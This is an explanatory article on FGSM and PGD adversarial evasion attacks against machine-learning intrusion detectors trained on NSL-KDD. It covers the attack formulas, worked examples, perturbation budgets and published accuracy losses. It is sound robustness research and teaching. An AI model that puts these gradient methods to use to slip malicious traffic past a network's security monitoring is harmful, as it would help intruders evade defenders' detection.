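# FGSM and PGD evasion attacks on machine-learning intrusion detectors: accuracy and F1 losses on NSL-KDD

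## NSL-KDD and the detectors trained on it

A network intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alert when it sees a likely attack. Machine-learning versions learn from labelled examples to classify each connection as normal or malicious, and many of them classify more than 99% of connections correctly on the public benchmark NSL-KDD. Researchers have since attacked these detectors with two methods first designed for image classifiers, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD). Both use the detector's gradients to find small changes to a connection's numerical features that make the detector misclassify it. These attacks reduce accuracy, but there is disagreement about what the loss means. One view is that the detectors are fragile. Another is that the experiments exaggerate the damage because they allow changes that could not occur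 in real traffic. A third is that the 99% figure was already misleading before the attacks.

### Signatures and learned detection

Signature-based detectors, the older kind, compare incoming traffic with a database of patterns that known attacks leave. Debicha, Debatty and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* that these systems are very accurate on attacks in the database but cannot recognise a zero-day exploit, one that nobody has catalogued yet. Anomaly-based detectors model normal traffic and flag whatever departs from it. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues (2009) observed in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* that commercial products mostly used signatures because they were predictable and accurate, while academic researchers preferred anomaly detection for its promise against novel attacks.

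Most learned detectors are supervised classifiers, though papers usually describe them loosely as anomaly detectors. They train on thousands of records labeled as attacks and thousands labeled as normal, and they fit a boundary between the two groups. An unfamiliar attack may fall on the wrong side of that boundary.

### From a simulated air base to NSL-KDD

The traffic in NSL-KDD dates from 1998, when MIT Lincoln Labs simulated the local network of a typical US Air Force base for an evaluation programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The lab ran attacks against the network and recorded nine weeks of raw traffic. The 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, used a version of this data. *Intrusion Detector Learning*, the task description hosted by the University of California, Irvine, defines a connection as a sequence of packets between two addresses, with a definite start and end.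 Each connection became one record, with a row of features and a label that is either "normal" or the name of one specific attack.

Most records in KDD Cup 99 are duplicates. When Tavallaee and colleagues removed them, the training set shrank from 4,898,431 records to 1,074,992 and the test set from 311,027 to 77,289. In the training set, 93% of the attack records were redundant. A model trained on such data gets many copies of the same traffic and very few examples of rarer intrusions, which are often more harmful.

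The records left after removing duplicates were still very easy to classify, so the team also thinned out the easy ones. They trained seven common learning methods three times each, had all 21 resulting models label every record, and grouped the records by how many models labelled them correctly. From each group, they kept a fraction equal to one minus that group's share of the distinct records. All 21 models had correctly labelled 93.8% of the distinct training records, so the team kept only about 6.2% of those (62,557 out of 1,008,297). They kept all 407 of the hardest training records. The resulting dataset, NSL-KDD, has two official files, KDDTrain+ with 125,973 records and KDDTest+ with 22,544.

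The attacks fall into four classes. Debicha and colleagues give class counts for the two parts into which they divided KDDTrain+, and adding the parts together gives the make-up of the whole file:

| Class | What the attacker does | Records in KDDTrain+ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (no attack) | 67,343 | 53.5% |
| Denial of service (DoS) | Overloads a machine so that it cannot serve legitimate users | 45,927 | 36.5% |
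| Probe | Scans a network for information that helps to get past its controls | 11,656 | 9.3% |
| Remote to local (R2L) | Gains local access to a machine without having an account on it | 995 | 0.8% |
| User to root (U2R) | Starts from an ordinary account and gains full control | 52 | 0.04% |

Most experiments merge the four attack classes into one and ask the detector only for "normal" or "attack".

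KDDTest+ contains attack types that a detector trained on KDDTrain+ has never seen. Each NSL-KDD file samples from the corresponding KDD Cup 99 file, and UCI counts 24 attack types in the KDD Cup 99 training data and 14 more that occur only in the test data. Some researchers test on KDDTest+, while others hold back part of KDDTrain+ instead. Debicha and colleagues did the latter with an 80/20 split, on which their neural network reached 99.61% accuracy. The choice of test set considerably affects the clean score, which is the accuracy or F1 on unaltered test records.

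The University of New Brunswick, where NSL-KDD originated, currently lists the dataset as unavailable. Copies still circulate, including one that Saad (2025) uploaded to the research repository Zenodo as *NSL-KDD Dataset*.

### What a record contains

Each record has 41 features, 38 of them numerical and three categorical (protocol, service and connection status). Nine are basic features that describe the connection, such as its duration and the number of bytes sent each way. Thirteen are content features, which use the data inside the packets to record things such as failed logins and whether someone obtained a root shell (a command line with full control of the machine). Detectors need these features to catch R2L and U2R attacks, which often take a single connection and leave no repeated pattern in the traffic.

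The remaining 19 are traffic features, which compare the connection with other recent ones. Nine of them cover the previous two seconds, giving the number of connections to the same host or service and the share that ended in errors. A two-second window would miss an attacker who probes one port a minute, so the other ten use a window of 100 connections to the same host.

Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute that catalogues intrusion datasets, prints several raw rows from KDDTrain+. Here are the more telling columns of one of them, an attack called neptune, next to an ordinary web request:

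| Feature | Group | Neptune (DoS) | Normal web request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration, in seconds | basic | 0 | 0 |
| Protocol | basic | tcp | tcp |
| Service | basic | private | http |
| Connection status | basic | S0 | SF |
| Bytes sent to the server | basic | 0 | 281 |
| Bytes sent back | basic | 0 | 1,951 |
| Logged in | content | 0 | 1 |
| Connections to same host | traffic, 2 seconds | 144 | 30 |
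| Connections to same service | traffic, 2 seconds | 15 | 31 |
| Share with SYN errors | traffic, 2 seconds | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Share to same service | traffic, 2 seconds | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Host connection count | traffic, longer window | 255 | 77 |

Neptune floods a server with requests to open a connection (SYN packets) and never completes any of them. In the row, no data moved in either direction, the status S0 marks an opening request without a reply, and 144 connections went to the same host within two seconds, all with SYN errors. The host count of 255 seems inconsistent with a documented window of 100 connections. The raw rows end with a difficulty score from 0 to 21, based on how many of the 21 models labelled the record correctly. The score doesn't describe the traffic, so anyone training a detector has to drop it.

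The columns also depend on one another. For example, a same-service share of 0.10 is about 15 connections out of 144. An intruder can change the counts and rates only by changing the packets, and cannot change one of these figures without changing the related ones. A record is valid if real traffic could produce all its feature values together.

### From records to model inputs

Neural networks and logistic regression need numerical inputs. One-hot encoding converts a categorical feature into one column for each possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Protocol has three values (icmp, tcp and udp, in that order), so tcp becomes 0, 1, 0. Service has dozens of values and accounts for most of the new columns. With the 38 numerical features, the input has about 121 columns.

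The numerical features then need a common scale. SCI2S, a research group at the University of Granada, lists the ranges in a 10% subset of the older KDD Cup 99: duration runs from 0 to 58,329 seconds and bytes sent to about 693 million, while the error rates run from 0 to 1. Without scaling, the byte counts would swamp everything else. Min-max scaling maps each feature onto the interval from 0 to 1:

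scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

On the ranges just given, the web request's 281 bytes become about 0.0000004. Standardisation, which Debicha and colleagues used, subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the result has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no fixed upper limit.

Feature scaling determines how much an attack can change a record. Attack papers state a perturbation budget, epsilon, which is the largest change allowed to any one feature after scaling. With min-max scaling, a budget of 0.01 allows a change of 1% of a feature's range, which is almost 7 million bytes for a byte count, nearly ten minutes for duration, and one percentage point for an error rate. With standardisation, the same budget allows a change of a hundredth of a standard deviation. Budgets from papers that scaled their data differently therefore cannot be compared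 directly.

### Four kinds of detector

Logistic regression is the simplest of the common detectors. It multiplies each input column by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a sum z, and converts z into a probability of attack, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The detector reports an attack when this probability is above 0.5. The boundary between the two outputs is flat. With two features it would be a straight line, and here it is the equivalent in 121 dimensions.

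A multilayer perceptron is a basic neural network made of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple non-linear function, which lets the decision boundary curve. Debicha and colleagues' perceptron has two hidden layers of 512 units and a final step that converts the output into probabilities for "normal" and "anomaly". Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct labels. For both logistic regression and the perceptron, one can calculate how the loss responds to a slight change in each input feature. These responses form the gradient with respect to the input, which FGSM and PGD use to craft their attacks.

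Random forests and XGBoost are tree ensembles, models that combine many decision trees. A decision tree compares features with thresholds, checking for example whether the SYN error share is above 0.5 or whether there are more than 100 connections to the host. A random forest grows its trees independently, each on a random sample of the records and with a random choice of features at each split, and pools their votes. XGBoost grows its trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. In both models, the output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives FGSM and PGD no direction in which to perturb the input.

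### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Suppose a detector faces 100 test records, 40 attacks and 60 normal connections, with these results:

| | Detector reports attack | Detector reports normal |
|---|---|---|
| Actual attack | 30 | 10 |
| Actually normal | 5 | 55 |

This table is a confusion matrix, and the usual scores all come from it. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, (30 + 55) / 100 = 85%. Precision is the share of alerts that were right, 30 / 35 ≈ 0.86. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector caught, 30 / 40 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

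F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.80

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing. If 60% of the records were normal, a detector that reported every record as normal would have 60% accuracy but a recall and an F1 of zero. Accuracy also changes little when a detector fails on a rare class. Missing every U2R record in KDDTrain+ would lower it by 0.04 percentage points.

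F1 depends on which class it is calculated for. The 0.80 above is for the class "attack", while the same table gives 0.88 for "normal". Some papers report an average over the classes, so two F1 figures may differ even when the detectors perform identically.

### The vocabulary of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the terms used to describe attacks. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition for comment in November. The draft concentrates on agentic systems, which are AI programs that take actions on their own, and still classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

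In an evasion attack, the adversary changes the input until the model misclassifies it, without altering the trained model. Tampering with the training data is called poisoning. NIST calls the altered input an adversarial example. For images, the change usually has to be invisible to a person, but people don't look at connection records that way. Vassilev and colleagues note that in cybersecurity an adversarial example has to respect the constraints of the application and its features. For NSL-KDD, this means that it should be a valid record.

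A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture, and can compute its gradients. Few intruders know this much, but Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test the system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and can at most send it inputs and observe the outputs, which may be labels alone or include probabilities. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and might know, for example, which features the detector uses but not its weights. An attacker without access to the target's gradients can also train a substitute model, use it to compute altered records, and try those records on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it allows gradient methods to be used against tree ensembles.

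Researchers often report the attack success rate, the share of initially correct predictions that the attack turns into errors. This rate does not translate directly into lost accuracy or F1. For example, an attack might have a 40% success rate against the detector above, which gave 85 correct answers. If the researcher alters every record, 12 of the 30 detected attacks and 22 of the 55 correctly passed normal connections become errors. Assuming the 15 original mistakes stay mistakes, accuracy falls from 85% to 51% and F1 from 0.80 to 0.42. If the researcher alters only the malicious records, which are the ones an intruder would want to disguise, accuracy falls to 73% and F1 to 0.57.

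## How FGSM and PGD change a flow record

FGSM and PGD reverse the training of a detector, as Debicha and colleagues explain, by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the record to raise the loss. Both methods keep every feature within the perturbation budget. FGSM computes the gradient once and takes one large step, while PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one.

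### FGSM: one step to the edge of the budget

Write L(x, y) for the loss on a record x with correct label y, and g for the gradient, which has one slope for each feature. If the attacker adds a small change δ to the record, the loss becomes approximately

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

This first-order approximation treats the loss as an even slope around the record. The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while no single δ exceeds the budget ε in size. Each term involves only one feature, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately: raise a feature by the full ε where its slope is positive, and lower it by the full ε where its slope is negative. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the attack in this way and named it the fast gradient sign method:

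x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient g, and the sign function turns each slope into +1, −1 or 0.

FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because its budget limits the change to each feature separately. If the budget limited the Euclidean length of the whole change, the best step would follow the gradient itself, changing the features with the steepest gradients most. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists that variant as the Fast Gradient L2 method. Some publications print the FGSM formula without the sign, including the paper by Debicha and colleagues and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). Read literally, that formula barely changes a record with a small gradient, and ε no longer caps the change. Debicha and colleagues ran their attacks with IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox,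 so the missing sign in their paper is probably a misprint rather than a different attack.

Small changes to many features can add up to a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a linear model with n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, FGSM shifts the score by ε × m × n. The total shift grows with the number of features, even though the cap on each one, ε, stays the same. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, while an encoded NSL-KDD record has about 121 columns. With the same ε and average weight, FGSM therefore shifts the score about one-sixth as much on NSL-KDD. This is one reason an ε that works on images may not work as well on connection records.

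### A record worked by hand

Suppose a logistic-regression detector uses three scaled features with weights −1, 2 and 3 and a constant of −2.5. A malicious record has the values 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The sum z, also known as the logit, is

z = (−1 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.6) + (3 × 0.9) − 2.5 = 1.2

This corresponds to a probability p of about 0.77, so the detector reports an attack. In logistic regression the slope of the loss for each feature is (p − y) times its weight, with y = 1 for an attack. Here p − y is −0.23, which gives a gradient of about (0.23, −0.46, −0.69). With a budget of 0.1, FGSM raises the first feature to 0.3 and lowers the others to 0.5 and 0.8:

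z′ = (−1 × 0.3) + (2 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.8) − 2.5 = 0.6

The logit has fallen by 0.6, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3). Larger budgets continue in a straight line:

| Budget | Altered record | Logit | Probability of attack | Detector's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.9) | 1.2 | 0.77 | attack |
| 0.1 | (0.3, 0.5, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.65 | attack |
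| 0.2 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.7) | 0.0 | 0.50 | on the boundary |
| 0.25 | (0.45, 0.35, 0.65) | −0.3 | 0.43 | normal |

Random changes of the same size are much less effective. Of the eight ways to add or subtract 0.1 on three features, only one lowers the logit by 0.6, and the average effect of all eight is zero.

The first-order approximation predicts that a budget of 0.1 will raise the loss from 0.26 to 0.40, slightly below the true value of 0.44. The direction is still exactly right, because the loss depends on the record only through z, and z is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore call FGSM exact for logistic regression. When they tested it on a logistic model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

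### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The formula above is untargeted: it raises the loss on the correct label and accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attack chooses the wrong answer in advance. The attacker picks a class t and lowers the loss for that class, which turns the plus sign into a minus:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

For a detector that outputs only "normal" or "attack", both formulas give the same step for an attack record. In the worked example, the gradient of the loss for "normal" is p times the weights, so stepping against it again moves each feature against its weight. Applied to normal traffic, the untargeted formula pushes records towards "attack", which produces false alarms instead of evasions.

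Untargeted and targeted attacks differ when a detector distinguishes all five NSL-KDD classes. An untargeted attack that turns a denial-of-service record into a probe counts as a success, but the detector still raises an alert. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the same problem with photographs, where an untargeted attack may only make a classifier confuse a Siberian husky with an Alaskan malamute. To force bigger mistakes, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. An intruder would target "normal". The success rate of an untargeted attack on a five-class detector therefore overstates evasion unless the researcher counts only the malicious records that end up classified as "normal".

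### PGD: many steps inside the same limits

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, arrived at PGD from the side of defence. They looked for model weights θ that keep the loss low even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every record:

minimise over θ: the average over all records of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

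S is the set of permitted changes, in this case every change that moves no feature by more than ε. The outer minimisation is the training of a robust model. The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the highest loss inside a box that extends ε to either side of the original record in every feature. FGSM attempts this search in a single step. PGD repeats the step and corrects it each time:

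xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The superscript t counts the steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection back into the box. The method has "descent" in its name because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. A complete run goes as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point inside the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, using the record's correct label.
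3. Move every feature by α in the direction of its gradient sign.
4. Project: if a feature is now more than ε from its original value, set it back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Clip: if a feature has left its valid range, such as 0 to 1 after min-max scaling, set it to the end of that range.
6. Return to step 2 until the planned number of iterations is complete.

The attacker can then restart from another random point and keep the most damaging result. Kurakin and colleagues' earlier Basic Iterative Method (BIM) runs the same loop but starts from the original record. Mądry and colleagues' PGD draws its random starting point once per run, although Debicha and colleagues write that PGD relaunches from many points at each iteration.

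Steps 4 and 5 fit into one expression. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives it for pixels, and for a min-max-scaled feature it becomes

new value = min(1, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, proposed value))

With a budget of 0.1, a feature at 0.95 can thus move between 0.85 and 1. Clipping affects NSL-KDD records more than this example suggests, because many values are already at an end of their range. The neptune record in the previous section has zero bytes in both directions and a SYN error share of 1, so each of these features can move in only one direction. If the gradient points the other way, clipping leaves the feature unchanged and the attack loses that part of its effect. Standardised features have no fixed ends, so the attacker must take limits from the data. Without limits, the attack can produce impossible values such as a negative duration.

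The step size and number of iterations have to fit the budget, ε. If their product is smaller than ε, a run that starts from the original record cannot reach the edge of the box. A run that starts near one side needs up to 2ε to reach the other. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 steps of ε/4 on network traffic from ACI-IoT-2023 rather than NSL-KDD, which is enough to cross the whole box five times. Steps that are too large jump past the points where the loss is highest.

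Each PGD step requires one gradient computation. The most intensive attack Mądry and colleagues report used 100 steps and 20 restarts, or 2,000 gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM. To test whether restarts find points with higher loss, they also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended at many different places in the box, but with very similar losses. They conjecture from this that no other attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from images, and they acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

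### When the extra steps help

On a linear model, PGD with enough steps produces the same record as FGSM. The gradient has the same signs everywhere, so every PGD step moves the record in the same direction until it reaches the corner of the box that FGSM reaches in one step. In the worked example, a PGD run from the original record with a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.04 takes the first feature from 0.2 to 0.24, 0.28 and 0.32, and the projection sets it back to 0.3. The other two features likewise end at 0.5 and 0.8. No change within the budget can lower the logit by more than ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and FGSM achieves this maximum. PGD does worse if its steps don't use the whole budget. For example, five steps of 0.01 use half of it and leave the logit at 0.9. If a study finds that the two attacks do different amounts of damage to logistic regression at the same budget,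 the difference comes from their settings.

In a neural network the gradient changes as the record moves. Take a tiny network with one input and two hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its own input is positive:

z = 10 · max(0, x) + 30 · max(0, 0.45 − x) − 4.7

At x = 0.5 the second unit is off and the logit z is 0.3, so the detector classifies the record as an attack. Here z rises with x, so the attacker should lower x. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 moves x to 0.4, but this switches the second unit on and raises z to 0.8, further into the attack range. PGD with steps of 0.02, starting from the original record, moves x to 0.48, where z is 0.1, and then to 0.46, where z is −0.1 and the detector classifies the record as "normal".

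Real networks have hundreds of such units, and the differences are measurable. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network that classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and that they had already hardened by adversarial training:

| Attack on the hardened CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", a hardened MNIST network kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM and 89.3% under a PGD attack that computed 2,000 gradients. The paper also reports that with small perturbation budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same inputs as PGD. The gap between the two attacks thus depends on how much the loss surface curves within the budget.

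Researchers dispute how far networks depart from linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks whose output consists of many linear pieces. The original input and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. These results weaken the linear explanation and support recomputing the gradient along the way, as PGD does. FGSM can still be effective, since a step doesn't have to be the best one available to do damage.

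### When PGD stalls

PGD can also fail to find a weakness that exists. The gradient of the usual loss contains the factor p − y, which was −0.23 in the worked example and shrinks towards zero as the detector becomes more certain of the correct answer. PGD can still use a very small gradient, because the sign function turns 0.000001 into 1, but a gradient of exactly zero leaves the record where it is. This can happen once a logit exceeds about 17, because 32-bit arithmetic can then round the probability to exactly 1. Inactive hidden units also pass no gradient back to the input.

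Vanishing gradients are a particular risk with detectors that score above 99%, because a network that separates its training data almost perfectly tends to produce extreme logits. PGD then returns many records almost unchanged, the detector classifies them correctly, and its accuracy under attack looks better than it should. A random start may land on a point with a usable gradient. The attacker can also add a little random noise whenever the gradient approaches zero, or use a loss based directly on the logits, which does not flatten out in the same way. Mądry and colleagues tried a logit-based loss on their hardened networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps with this loss and 45.8% after 20 steps of ordinary PGD, so vanishing gradients probably did not distort the ordinary PGD result.

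Accuracy at a very large budget can reveal a weak attack without a second attack for comparison. Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.7. When pixels range from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each one by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell identical images apart. The same applies to min-max-scaled NSL-KDD records. An attacker who can alter every column of every record by up to 0.5 can set all values to 0.5. The detector then gives every record the same label, which is correct for at most 53.5% of records with the class shares of KDDTrain+. If accuracy is higher at that budget, the attack failed to find changes that would have lowered it.

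### What a budget of 0.01 permits

For images, Goodfellow and colleagues tie the budget to the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should ignore them too. The features in NSL-KDD have no common precision. After min-max scaling, the smallest possible change is 1 for a yes/no feature, 0.01 for an error rate (because the dataset records rates to two decimals), and less than a billionth for the number of bytes sent.

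The byte counts and the duration cause the most trouble, because a few extreme records set their range. *NSL KDD*, a copy of the dataset on the sharing platform Hugging Face, lists the maximum of each feature. It has 151,165 records, exactly as many as KDDTrain+ and its official 20% subset together, so the maxima should be those of KDDTrain+. The first 100 records show how far ordinary connections are from them:

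| Feature | Maximum | First 100 records | Change allowed by a min-max budget of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | about 42,900 s | 92 are 0 | about 429 s |
| Bytes sent to the server | about 1.38 billion | about half are below 30, the largest is 3,065 | about 13.8 million |
| Bytes sent back | about 1.31 billion | more than half are 0, the largest is 14,421 | about 13.1 million |

A budget of 0.01 can therefore turn the 281-byte web request from the previous section into an upload of almost 14 megabytes. Conversely, doubling the request to 562 bytes, which an intruder could do by padding it, changes the scaled value by only 0.0000002. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) describes how outliers compress ordinary values into a narrow range during scaling. For the difference between 0 and 281 bytes to shift a linear detector's logit by 1, the feature's weight would have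 to be about 4.9 million, and a budget of 0.01 could then shift the logit by 49,000.

Extreme records also inflate the standard deviation, which increases the change a standardised budget permits. A single connection with 1.38 billion bytes among 125,973 small ones produces a standard deviation of about 3.9 million bytes. A budget of 0.01 then permits a change of 39,000 bytes, far less than under min-max scaling but still more than ten times the largest value among those 100 records. The standard deviation of a rate between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5, so the same budget changes it by at most 0.005. A yes/no feature that is 1 in only one record out of a thousand has a standard deviation of about 0.03, and changing it from 0 to 1 takes a budget of about 32. The factor that converts a min-max budget into a standardised one therefore differs for every feature.

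Some intrusion-detection studies in the same survey take the logarithm of features with a wide range. Doing this to the byte count before min-max scaling would let the 281-byte request grow by about 66 bytes under a budget of 0.01. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) instead measures the budget in percentiles, so that a feature can move only past a fixed share of the training values. Based on the 100 records above, a budget of 0.01 would then keep the request between 255 and 287 bytes. *CaFA* (2025), which presents an attack for tabular data, keeps the standardised limit on the grounds that equal changes take different amounts of effort when features have different ranges. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) likewise divides each numerical change by the feature's standard deviation when it measures how visible an attack is.

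None of these scales suits the categorical features. Changing the protocol from tcp to udp means changing two one-hot columns by 1 each, but under min-max scaling a budget of 1 would also let every numerical feature cross its entire range. A budget of 0.1 yields a record that is 0.9 tcp and 0.1 udp. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) describes the same problem with limits on the overall length of a change, which either nearly rule out categorical changes or allow excessive numerical ones.

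*TabAttackBench* (2025), which compares attacks across several tabular datasets, looked for the perturbation budget at which each attack's success rate stops rising. That budget varied too much between models and datasets for direct comparisons to be sound, according to the paper. Its own tests use the most common value, which was 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD. On min-max-scaled NSL-KDD, a budget of 0.3 would let an attacker add more than 400 million bytes to a connection.

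## The view that neural detectors are fragile

Those who consider neural detectors fragile cite a result that researchers have reproduced many times since 2017. A network that classifies nearly every test record correctly gets most of the same records wrong after an attacker who knows its weights shifts each feature by no more than the perturbation budget. The size of the loss varies widely between studies, partly because the detectors differ and partly because the studies measure different things.

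### The first attacks, 2017 and 2018

One of the earliest experiments is *Adversarial Deep Learning Against Intrusion Detection Classifiers* (Rigaki, 2017), a master's thesis from Luleå University of Technology in Sweden. Rigaki tested whether attack methods from image research would work on intrusion detectors that the attacker knows nothing about. The methods were FGSM and the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which works out how strongly each feature influences the output and changes only the most influential ones. Rigaki used a multilayer perceptron to compute the altered records, then tested them on four other classifiers: a decision tree, a random forest, a majority vote and a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a flat boundary much as logistic regression does.

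Accuracy fell by between 5% and 28% in Rigaki's thesis. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021), a review of 61 studies, reports that JSMA reduced accuracy from 73% to as little as 45%. The linear support vector machine lost the most accuracy, about 27 points, and the random forest lost the least, 18 points, with a drop of only 6 points in F1. The 5% in the thesis probably refers to FGSM or to a different metric. JSMA altered about 6% of the features on average, which would be seven or eight of 121 columns. FGSM altered all of them, and Rigaki concluded that it was unsuitable for evading a real detector.

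Rigaki's experiment is only indirect evidence about neural networks, because it used a neural network as the substitute model and attacked other kinds of classifiers. Wang (2018), in *Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection With Adversaries*, directly attacked a neural detector, a multilayer perceptron trained on NSL-KDD. The attacks were FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W). The last two look for the smallest change that flips the label. DeepFool estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and steps just across it, and C&W treats the search as an optimisation problem.

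Wang measured the damage with the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack record a higher attack score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Alatwi and Morisset list these values:

| Attack on Wang's perceptron | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.94 |
| C&W | 0.80 |
| JSMA | 0.50 |
| FGSM | 0.44 |

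The AUC takes every possible alert threshold into account, so an operator can't repair a detector with an AUC of 0.44 by making it more sensitive. Its scores no longer separate attacks from normal traffic. The milder figure for C&W is harder to interpret, because an attack record that has only just crossed the boundary no longer triggers an alert but may still score higher than most unaltered normal traffic, in which case the AUC hardly changes. For denial-of-service attacks, the review also reports that the detection rate fell from 93% to 24%.

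Seven features accounted for most of the changes across Wang's attacks, and Wang discusses how an intruder could alter each of them in practice. Altering seven features looks more manageable than controlling all 41 that the detector measures, although a defender would also know which ones to protect. Like Rigaki, Wang considered JSMA the most realistic of the methods because it changes so few features.

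Other groups soon found similar losses on NSL-KDD. According to Alatwi and Morisset, Jeong and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network by an average of 44% with FGSM and 55% with JSMA, and that of an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) by 48% and 49%. Peng and colleagues compared a deep network with a support vector machine, a random forest and logistic regression under four attacks, including PGD. The deep network performed worst, with an AUC of 0.37.

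An early result from Martins and colleagues goes against the pattern. They attacked six kinds of classifier on the denial-of-service records of NSL-KDD and the newer CICIDS2017. The average AUC fell by 13% on NSL-KDD and by 40% on CICIDS2017, but a denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove added noise from records, lost only 1% on each. The type of network, its training and the dataset all matter, so a detector is not fragile simply because it is a neural network. Alatwi and Morisset attribute the larger loss on CICIDS2017 to its larger share of features that an attacker can modify.

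### From 99.61% to 8.85%

The 2021 experiment by Debicha and colleagues produced some of the starkest figures on NSL-KDD. The target was the perceptron from the first section, with its two hidden layers of 512 units. During training, dropout switched off a random fifth of the hidden units at each step, a common way to stop a network from memorising its training data. The test set, the fifth of KDDTrain+ that the team had held back, comes to 25,193 records. The attacker knew the whole network and ran untargeted attacks on the test records:

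| Attack | Accuracy | Test records still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.61% | about 25,095 |
| FGSM | 14.13% | about 3,560 |
| BIM | 8.85% | about 2,230 |
| PGD | 8.85% | about 2,230 |

Random guessing would score about 50%. The attacked network does far worse because the attacks use the correct label of every record and alter the record to make the network less likely to predict that label. FGSM alone caused 94% of the total loss, with one gradient computation per record. The additional steps of BIM and PGD made the network misclassify about 1,330 more records. PGD's random starting point made no measurable difference, since BIM, which starts from the original record, gave the same accuracy to two decimals.

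These figures are upper limits on the network's robustness. PGD left 2,230 records (8.85%) correctly classified, and these may include some on which the gradient vanished and the attack stalled. A better attack with the same budget might leave fewer, but the errors PGD already found would remain. Supporters of the fragility view can therefore argue that a flaw in the attack would normally make a detector look stronger than it is, if one accepts the changes the attack was allowed to make.

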